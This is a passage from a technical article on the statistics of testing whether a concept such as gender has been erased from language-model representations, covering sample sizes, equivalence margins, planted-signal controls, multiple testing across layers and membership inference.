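| 5,000 | 51.5% | 6,600 |
| 10,000 | 52.1% | 3,600 |
| 50,000 | 53.6% | 1,200 |
| 200,000 | 54.5% | 770 |
| Unlimited | 55.0% | 620 |

Researchers can detect this leftover concept information with fewer training examples if they use more test examples. About 11,600 labelled examples are enough if they use slightly under half for training, but a study with only 1,000 training examples would need 31,500 in total.

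For a claim of absence, more test examples cannot make up for too few training examples. The probe trained on 1,000 examples has an advantage of 0.7 points. With a margin of one point, it would pass the one-sided equivalence test about 18% of the time on 15,457 test examples, 57% of the time on 100,000, and almost always on 400,000. The larger test sets would make the researchers more confident, correctly, that this probe's advantage is below one point, but the best linear probe would still have an advantage of five points.

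#### Planning from a pilot study

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for choosing training and test set sizes for comparing two probing set-ups, such as the same probe on two language models. Researchers run a small pilot study and record the difference in accuracy. They then choose a training set large enough that, according to a bound from learning theory, each probe's accuracy is within half that difference of the best in its class. They use a power analysis to check whether the test set is large enough.

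Zhu and colleagues compared probes for verb tense on word vectors and on copies with added random noise. With a noise variance of 0.1, 1,024 test examples were enough to tell the two apart with 80% power. When they reduced the variance to 0.03, they needed up to 16,384 examples.

The training-set recommendations are less reliable. In one comparison, they ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million examples depending on the pilot. Zhu and colleagues also miscount the possible linear probes. They multiply the 2³² values a weight can take by the number of weights, when they should raise 2³² to the power of the number of weights. For vectors with 4,096 coordinates and a gap of at most five points, they recommend 40,000 training examples, but the corrected count gives about 73 million. Nearly all of their measured accuracies stayed within the smaller bound, presumably because real data are easier than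 the worst case. Their recommendations may therefore be useful as rules of thumb, but they do not guarantee that a probe is close to the best one.

The method also suits erasure poorly because it depends on a visible difference in the pilot. After erasure, the difference from chance is close to zero, so the recommended training set becomes enormous. Zhu and colleagues advise against collecting more data in such cases, and suggest that researchers can infer there is no difference if repeated small studies give almost indistinguishable results. The erased tweets are a counterexample, because the leftover dialect information showed up only in the larger subsamples. Erasure researchers should base their sample size on the margin they want to rule out rather than on the pilot's result.

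A learning curve is a more direct way to check whether a probe has enough training data. Researchers train the same probe on, for example, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training data, and measure its advantage each time. If the advantage is still rising when all the data is used, the final score understates what the probe could learn with more. A flat curve is weaker evidence that more data wouldn't help, because some signals appear only once the training set passes a certain size, as in Carmichael's study.

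### What accuracy tests lose

A test based on accuracy needs more data than the best test to detect the same difference. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021), the final version of the 2016 paper, compares a linear classifier with Hotelling's T² test and its variants, which compare the class averages directly. For normally distributed data with many dimensions and balanced classes, the classifier's relative efficiency is 1/√π, or 0.564, so it needs about 1.8 times as many examples for the same power.

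Rosenblatt (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found the same weakness in simulations and examined possible causes, including the limited number of values accuracy can take and the inefficient use of data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, point out that accuracy also treats a probe's confident answer far from the decision boundary the same as an uncertain one near it, which adds noise.

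Researchers can retain the probe's confidence information by comparing its average score for women with its average score for men. If the scores in each class follow bell curves with equal spread, this comparison needs 2/π, or 64%, as many test examples as a test of accuracy. For a probe whose accuracy is one percentage point above chance, the number falls from about 15,500 to 9,800. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) supports this approach for linear discriminants. Its test based on predicted probabilities matches the power of Hotelling's test in large samples, while tests based on accuracy have less power.

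These comparisons favour the direct tests because the classes differ only in their averages, which is the kind of difference Hotelling's test is designed to detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used less convenient data, trying to distinguish machine-learning papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning with 216 test examples. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial. A kernel test that compares all pairs of examples detected it in 91% of trials, and a faster version detected it in 26%.

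Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised test when data are scarce and researchers know what difference to expect, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the difference is hard to specify. Erased vectors usually fit the second case, since the eraser has removed the obvious differences. As a compromise, Liu and colleagues train a network to learn a kernel on one part of the data, then use that kernel in a permutation test on the rest. In their example, the two distributions have the same nine clusters and differ only in the shapes within them. An ordinary Gaussian kernel needs many examples to detect this difference, whereas the learned kernel can adapt to each cluster.

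A more sensitive test helps researchers find leftover information, but it does not by itself show that accuracy is below a margin. They still need either a bound on accuracy or a margin stated in the units of the measure the test uses.

### A planted signal of known size

Power formulas assume a value for the probe's advantage. Researchers can test whether a probe would learn to use a small amount of leftover concept information by adding some deliberately and checking whether the probe detects it. Ferrara states that a null result matters only if the signal exists and the method can detect it. To check the method, Ferrara ran the whole analysis on a model trained to report changes to its activations.

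A strong positive control is not enough to establish that a signal is absent. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to detect from a model's activations whether it recognises information it does not reveal. In one condition, the recognition score was 0.300, compared with a baseline of 0.339 for unknown items, and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.086. A positive control scored 0.751, and the paper concludes that the signal was genuinely absent. The control shows that the method could detect a strong signal, but not whether it could detect one a tenth as strong.

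Artificial data allow finer control because researchers can set their structure directly. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, tested its analysis on artificial vectors. When the vectors contained no effect, the analysis reported an effect in fewer than 10% of cases, except for one type of effect in the vectors with the fewest coordinates, where the rate was 14%. When the researchers planted an overlap between two components of vectors with 2,048 coordinates, the analysis detected it in 89% of runs. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) also used implanted signals to check the sensitivity of an analysis of brain recordings.

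For an erased representation, researchers can plant a signal without changing the vectors at all, by inventing a new label:

1. Choose a rule that divides the erased vectors into two equal halves, such as a cut-off along a random direction.
2. Give each biography an artificial label that agrees with the rule with probability ½ + δ and disagrees otherwise.
3. Run the whole evaluation on the artificial label, with the same training and test sizes, probe settings and method of choosing among probes as for gender.
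4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with, say, 100 sets of artificial labels, and count how often the evaluation finds near-absence within the margin δ.

The best possible probe for the artificial label follows the rule and has an advantage of exactly δ. It cannot do better because the vectors contain no information about the random disagreements. A sound evaluation should therefore claim near-absence in at most about five of the 100 runs. If it makes that claim much more often, the probe is failing to learn a leftover of the size the researchers want to rule out.

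A probe can easily miss a planted advantage when it has too few training examples. Suppose the planted rule is a cut-off along a random direction, the vectors have 768 uncorrelated coordinates with equal spread, and δ is 0.02. A linear probe that classifies by the difference between the class averages, trained on 50,000 biographies, would recover only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2-point advantage. With 3,865 test examples, the one-sided equivalence test would lead to a false conclusion of near-absence in about two runs out of three. The probe would need roughly 750,000 training examples to recover half of the advantage. Real coordinates are correlated, so the problem may be milder in practice, and running the control would show by how much.

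Researchers should also vary the shape of the rule. A cut-off tests for linear leftovers. To test for the kind of pattern networks missed in Akbari and colleagues' experiment, researchers can divide the vectors into 1,000 small clusters and choose the rule's answer for each cluster at random, keeping the two halves equal. For each shape, they can raise the planted advantage in steps until the evaluation detects it in 80% of runs, then report the advantage at that point. A reader would then know, for example, that the evaluation usually detects a linear leftover of three points but misses a clustered one below ten. These controls cover only the shapes that researchers plant, and they would still miss a random table with a separate entry for every vector.

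### Many layers and many probes

Researchers often probe every layer of a model. The effect on the number of examples needed depends on whether they are looking for leftover information or claiming that there is none.

#### Searching for leakage

Researchers who test each of a model's 24 layers at the 5% level have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm when no concept information remains, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the number of test examples needed to detect a one-point advantage at a given layer from about 15,500 to 34,000.

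Other corrections need fewer examples. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. *A Lie Detector Test* instead takes the highest score over all layers for each shuffle of the labels. This works well when neighbouring layers have similar scores, because the highest of 24 similar scores is not much higher than a single one. Jia uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. That suits a first search for layers that need further erasure.

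The cutoff should be a fixed percentile of the shuffled scores. The highest shuffled score is a flawed cutoff because it tends to rise as researchers add shuffles. Ferrara found this flaw in an automatic check on two probes, which failed even though both probes had beaten all 200 shuffles.

Every correction of this kind makes leftover information harder to detect. With 5,000 test examples, Bonferroni correction cuts the power to detect a one-point advantage at a given layer from 41% to about 7%. This makes it easier for researchers to find no significant leakage at any layer and claim that the information is absent. The study of grammaticality also requires a probe to beat the shuffled average by at least five percentage points. This is a reasonable standard for calling a probe successful, but a probe that misses it may still have a four-point advantage.

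#### Claiming absence everywhere

To claim that gender is nearly absent from every layer, researchers need every layer to pass its own equivalence test. As with several probes, they do not have to correct the 5% level for multiple testing, but requiring every test to pass reduces power. If each of 24 independent tests has an 80% chance of passing when gender is absent, all of them will pass only 0.5% of the time.

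For an 80% chance that all 24 layers pass, each layer needs about a 99% chance of passing. This raises the one-sided requirement from 1.55/δ² to about 4.0/δ², or from 3,865 to 10,000 test examples for a margin of two percentage points. With ten probes at each layer, an 80% chance that all 240 tests pass requires about 14,100 examples. The same examples can be used for every layer and probe, and the requirement is somewhat lower if the results are correlated. These figures assume no true advantage at any layer. A layer with a remaining advantage of one percentage point would need about 15,500 examples to pass its own test with 80% power.

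Even if every layer passes the test, the layers together may still reveal the concept. Suppose one layer contains a random sign, equally likely to be positive or negative, and another contains the same sign for women and the opposite sign for men. Neither layer reveals anything about gender by itself, but a probe given both can identify everyone's gender by checking whether the signs match. A claim about the whole model therefore requires a probe that takes several layers as input. Such a probe has more coordinates and needs more training examples.

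## How small a leftover is small enough

Halving the margin quadruples the number of test examples needed, so researchers have a practical reason to choose a wide one. But a margin is a judgement about how much leftover information does harm, and no test can supply it. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), which discusses language models that simulate people's responses, takes the usual position that researchers should base the margin on the intended use and fix it in advance, in the units of the quantity they compare.

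Researchers can set the margin for an erased representation by deriving it from the decisions people will make with the representation, comparing the leftover with a reference quantity, or adopting an outside body's convention. These methods leave the judgement of what is small enough to the representation's users, the researchers, or a regulator, respectively.

### Starting from consequences

Suppose an employer runs a classifier on erased biographies to decide whom to interview. As in the certificates of Jovanović and colleagues, the gap between the share of women and the share of men it selects cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is twice the best possible advantage. If no probe has an advantage above 0.01, no selection rule can produce a gap of more than two percentage points. An employer who will accept a gap of at most g should therefore set δ = g/2.

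The acceptable gap depends on the share of applicants the employer selects. A gap of two percentage points matters little if the employer interviews 51% of one group and 49% of the other, but it is serious if the shares are 6% and 4%. US employment regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. With equal numbers of women and men and an overall selection rate of s, that rule allows a gap of up to 2s/9, so the margin should be s/9. The margin is 0.056 if the employer interviews half of all applicants and 0.0056 if it interviews one in twenty.

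This derivation requires a bound on the performance of the best possible probe, not just a trained one. It also assumes that the employer's classifier receives only the erased representation as input.

The organisation that releases a representation often does not know how others will use it. In that case, it has to set the margin for the most sensitive use it can foresee, and that margin may be far stricter than most users need.

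### Starting from a reference

Researchers can instead express the leftover as a share of what a probe could read before erasure. He et al. do this by dividing the AUC's excess over 0.5 after erasure by its excess before. If researchers allow 5% of the original advantage over chance to remain, the margin is about 0.025 for gender in the biographies, which a probe originally predicted with 99.4% accuracy. For an attribute that a probe originally predicted with 60% accuracy, it is 0.005. But decisions made with the erased vectors depend only on what is left in them, so the higher original accuracy doesn't justify allowing five times as much leftover gender information.

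The original advantage is more useful as a check on a margin that researchers have chosen for other reasons. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* points out that a simulation that does not respond at all passes an equivalence test if people's own response is small compared with the margin. Similarly, if a probe predicts a concept with only 52% accuracy before erasure, a margin of three points would let the unedited vectors pass. Researchers can run the equivalence test on the unedited vectors first and choose a narrower margin if those vectors pass.

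The leftover could also be compared with what people could infer without the representation. In the X-ray data, the rates of collapsed lung with and without a chest tube differ by about 0.77. He et al. show that anyone who knows the diagnosis can therefore predict the tube with an AUC of ½ + 0.77/2, or about 0.885. One might call the leftover acceptable if an attacker with only the erased vectors does no better than this.

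After LEACE, the attacker did worse than the reference, so the release met this standard. Yet the vectors still revealed which patients with the same diagnosis had tubes. An attacker who beats the reference must be using information beyond the diagnosis, but He et al. warn that one who doesn't beat it may be using such information too. They also set a margin in advance for how much more their own eraser could leak within diagnoses than LEACE. That margin supports the claim that their eraser is not much leakier than LEACE, but not the claim that little information is left.

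Variation between random seeds is easy to measure, but it is a better margin for comparing two erasers than for showing that a concept is absent. If retraining a probe moves its accuracy by half a point, a smaller difference between two erasers is unlikely to affect which one to use. A leftover of that size may still matter, because seed variation goes in both directions and averages out over many runs, whereas leftover gender information can push every decision the same way. A margin based on seed variation would also be wider for researchers with noisier methods.

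### Starting from a convention

Drug regulators set the acceptable difference themselves instead of leaving it to each researcher. To approve a generic drug, they generally require that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its average exposure in the blood to the original drug's lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetric for ratios, since 1/0.80 = 1.25. They reflect a judgement that differences of about 20% do not matter clinically for most drugs. European regulators narrow the range to about 90% to 111% for drugs whose effective dose is close to a harmful one.

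A conventional margin stops researchers from choosing one to suit their results and makes results from different laboratories comparable. The drug rule is credible because one body sets it for a fairly uniform purpose and tightens it where errors are more dangerous. Concept erasure has no such body, and its uses range from studying how a model processes grammar to screening job applicants. A single margin for all of them would probably be too strict for some and too lax for others.

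### Margins in recent language-model studies

Recent studies of language models often use margins of 0.02, 0.03 or 0.05, but these numbers have different units, and few of the studies derive them from the harm a leftover of that size could cause.

Singh registered a margin of two percentage points of accuracy before auditing claims about compressed models, and describes it as the one "the field implicitly uses". This appeal to convention is weak because none of the audited claims stated a margin.

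Carmichael set the margin between linear and neural network probes at 0.03 by doubling 0.015, the most that the score changed when a different one of a model's three best layers was used. A difference of 0.03 is therefore larger than the effect of an arbitrary choice of layer, but a user cannot tell from this whether the difference matters.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gives a more practical reason for its margin of five points. It compares eight models that perform similarly on a measure of fidelity and trail a better group by 30 to 48 points. The paper describes five points as an order of magnitude smaller than that gap and negligible for choosing a model. Five points is actually a sixth of the smallest gap, but the paper does tie its margin to a decision someone has to make. It also repeats its tests with margins of three and seven points.

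*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also uses a margin of five points, the same as its threshold for a preference effect. It warns that passing the test is compatible with an effect at that threshold. This is too cautious, since a passed test rejects effects of five points or more. Five points is the right margin if it is the smallest effect that matters. The sample of only three paired runs is the weaker part of the evidence.

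*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much the verdict can depend on the margin. It compares the prediction error, or loss, of language models that differ in how they route text to specialised sub-networks. Of ten pairs, five were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03 or 0.05. The study also includes a control router that it treats as not equivalent. The control's loss differed from that of the best variant by 0.033, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. That interval lies entirely inside a margin of 0.05, so the control would also have counted as equivalent with that margin.

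Wider margins have even less support. *PRISM* (2026) tests a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the results were known, and states that nobody had established that a difference of this size is negligible. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) uses ten points and acknowledges that its archived materials don't justify this choice by deployment costs or statistical power.

Erasure researchers who copied any of these numbers would be relying on a judgement made about a different question. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* recommends publishing the confidence interval beside the margin, which at least lets readers apply their own margin.

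### Many items with the same concept value

An advantage that is negligible for one item can identify the concept almost with certainty when many items share the same value of the concept. For example, all posts by one author are labeled with the author's gender, and all tokens in a biography are labeled with the subject's gender.

Suppose a probe guesses the gender of an author from each of m posts and takes a majority vote. Each guess is right with probability ½ + A, and the errors are independent given the author's gender. The number of right guesses then has a mean of m/2 + Am and a standard deviation of about √m/2. The mean lies 2A√m standard deviations above the halfway point, so the vote is right with probability about

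Φ(2A√m).

With A = 0.02 and m = 2,500, this is Φ(2), or about 98%. A leftover that limits the gap to four points in decisions about single posts would therefore allow a gap of about 95 points in decisions about authors.

Weak evidence can add up in real data, as it does in membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a given text. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024), the AUC on scientific papers was just over 0.53 for a single paragraph, 0.75 for a document and 0.9 for a collection of documents. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.53 corresponds to an advantage of about 0.02.

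In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated part of a language model's official training after inserting one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They measured how much more probable each document was under their model than under the original. For documents that the model had seen once, this measure had an AUC of 0.767. Averaging it over groups of ten documents raised the AUC to 0.949, and over groups of twenty to 0.990. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the method caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones, yet 13 matched pairs were enough to detect, with 80% power, that the model had been trained on a collection.

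#### Correlated errors

The errors on one author's posts are rarely independent. A woman who writes mostly about a topic that the probe associates with men will mislead it again and again, and more of her posts will not correct the mistake. If any two guesses about the same author have a correlation of ρ, the vote is right with probability about

Φ(2A · √(m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))).

The table shows the result for A = 0.02.

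| Correlation ρ | 100 posts | 2,500 posts | 10,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 65% | 86% | 89% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 65% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |

With any positive correlation, accuracy levels off at Φ(2A/√ρ), however many posts there are. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) reports a similar pattern. Its membership test had an AUC of 0.62 on 100-token excerpts and 0.83 on 25,000-token excerpts. If the scores are normally distributed, using 250 times as much text helped only about as much as using ten independent short excerpts would have. This matches a correlation of roughly 0.1 between the scores of short excerpts from the same book.

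Banaei and colleagues found an error shared across papers, which averaging over more papers would not remove. Scientific papers they had never inserted also became more probable, by 0.042 per token, because the model had been exposed to similar papers. The effect of inserting a particular paper was only 0.023. Without unseen papers from the same field for comparison, a larger collection would have made a false conclusion look more certain.

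Correlation gives limited reassurance to someone claiming the information is absent, because the plateau applies to a majority vote by one probe. An attacker could do better by giving confident guesses more weight or by training a new probe on each author's average vector.

#### The unit of the decision

The margin should therefore apply to the unit that someone will act on. It should limit the advantage per post if a filter removes single posts, and the advantage per author if a platform suspends accounts or an advertiser builds profiles of users.

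Deriving a per-post margin from a per-author margin is usually impractical. If errors are independent across posts and each author has 2,500 posts, keeping the vote's advantage below 0.02 requires a per-post advantage below about 0.0005. Showing this with a one-sided equivalence test would take about six million unrelated posts. It is easier to pool each author's posts, train a probe on the pooled data and score it on new authors. Testing against a margin of 0.02 then takes about 3,900 balanced test authors, and the result reflects any correlation between errors on the same author's posts.

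### The demand for zero

Critics object that every margin permits some leakage. The objection is strongest when the average advantage is small but a few people are completely exposed. Suppose 2% of women have an erased vector that no man has, while the other women's vectors are distributed exactly like the men's. The best possible advantage is 0.01, but in a dataset with 50,000 women, 1,000 are identifiable with certainty. A margin on the advantage would not protect them. Researchers would have to limit how strongly any single vector can indicate gender. This is feasible with FARE because it bounds the share of women in every cell.

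*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) states the objection precisely for systems that may leak information when prompted. One example of a leak proves that the probability of a leak is above zero, but not that it exceeds a permitted threshold. A certificate that the probability is within the threshold can therefore be valid even when a leak is known, so it should not be read as "no leak".

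Defenders of margins reply that data can refute a claim of exactly zero but cannot verify it. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) generates 1,500 images from each model after erasure and counts how often the erased concept reappears. When it never reappears, the study reports an upper bound of 3/1,500, or 0.2%, on the rate of reappearance, because a higher rate would have produced at least one such image about 95% of the time. A service that generated a million images under the same conditions could produce up to 2,000 with the concept.

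The same limit applies to probes, since no finite test set can distinguish an advantage of zero from a sufficiently small one. An eraser can guarantee zero, for example by replacing every vector with the same constant, but doing so destroys everything else in the representation. If researchers required zero from erasers fitted to data, they could never claim success or, more likely, would treat a non-significant result as zero. They would then be accepting a leftover of unknown size, which is worse than accepting one below a stated margin. Using a margin is therefore justified, but a leftover below it does not justify the claim that "gender is gone".
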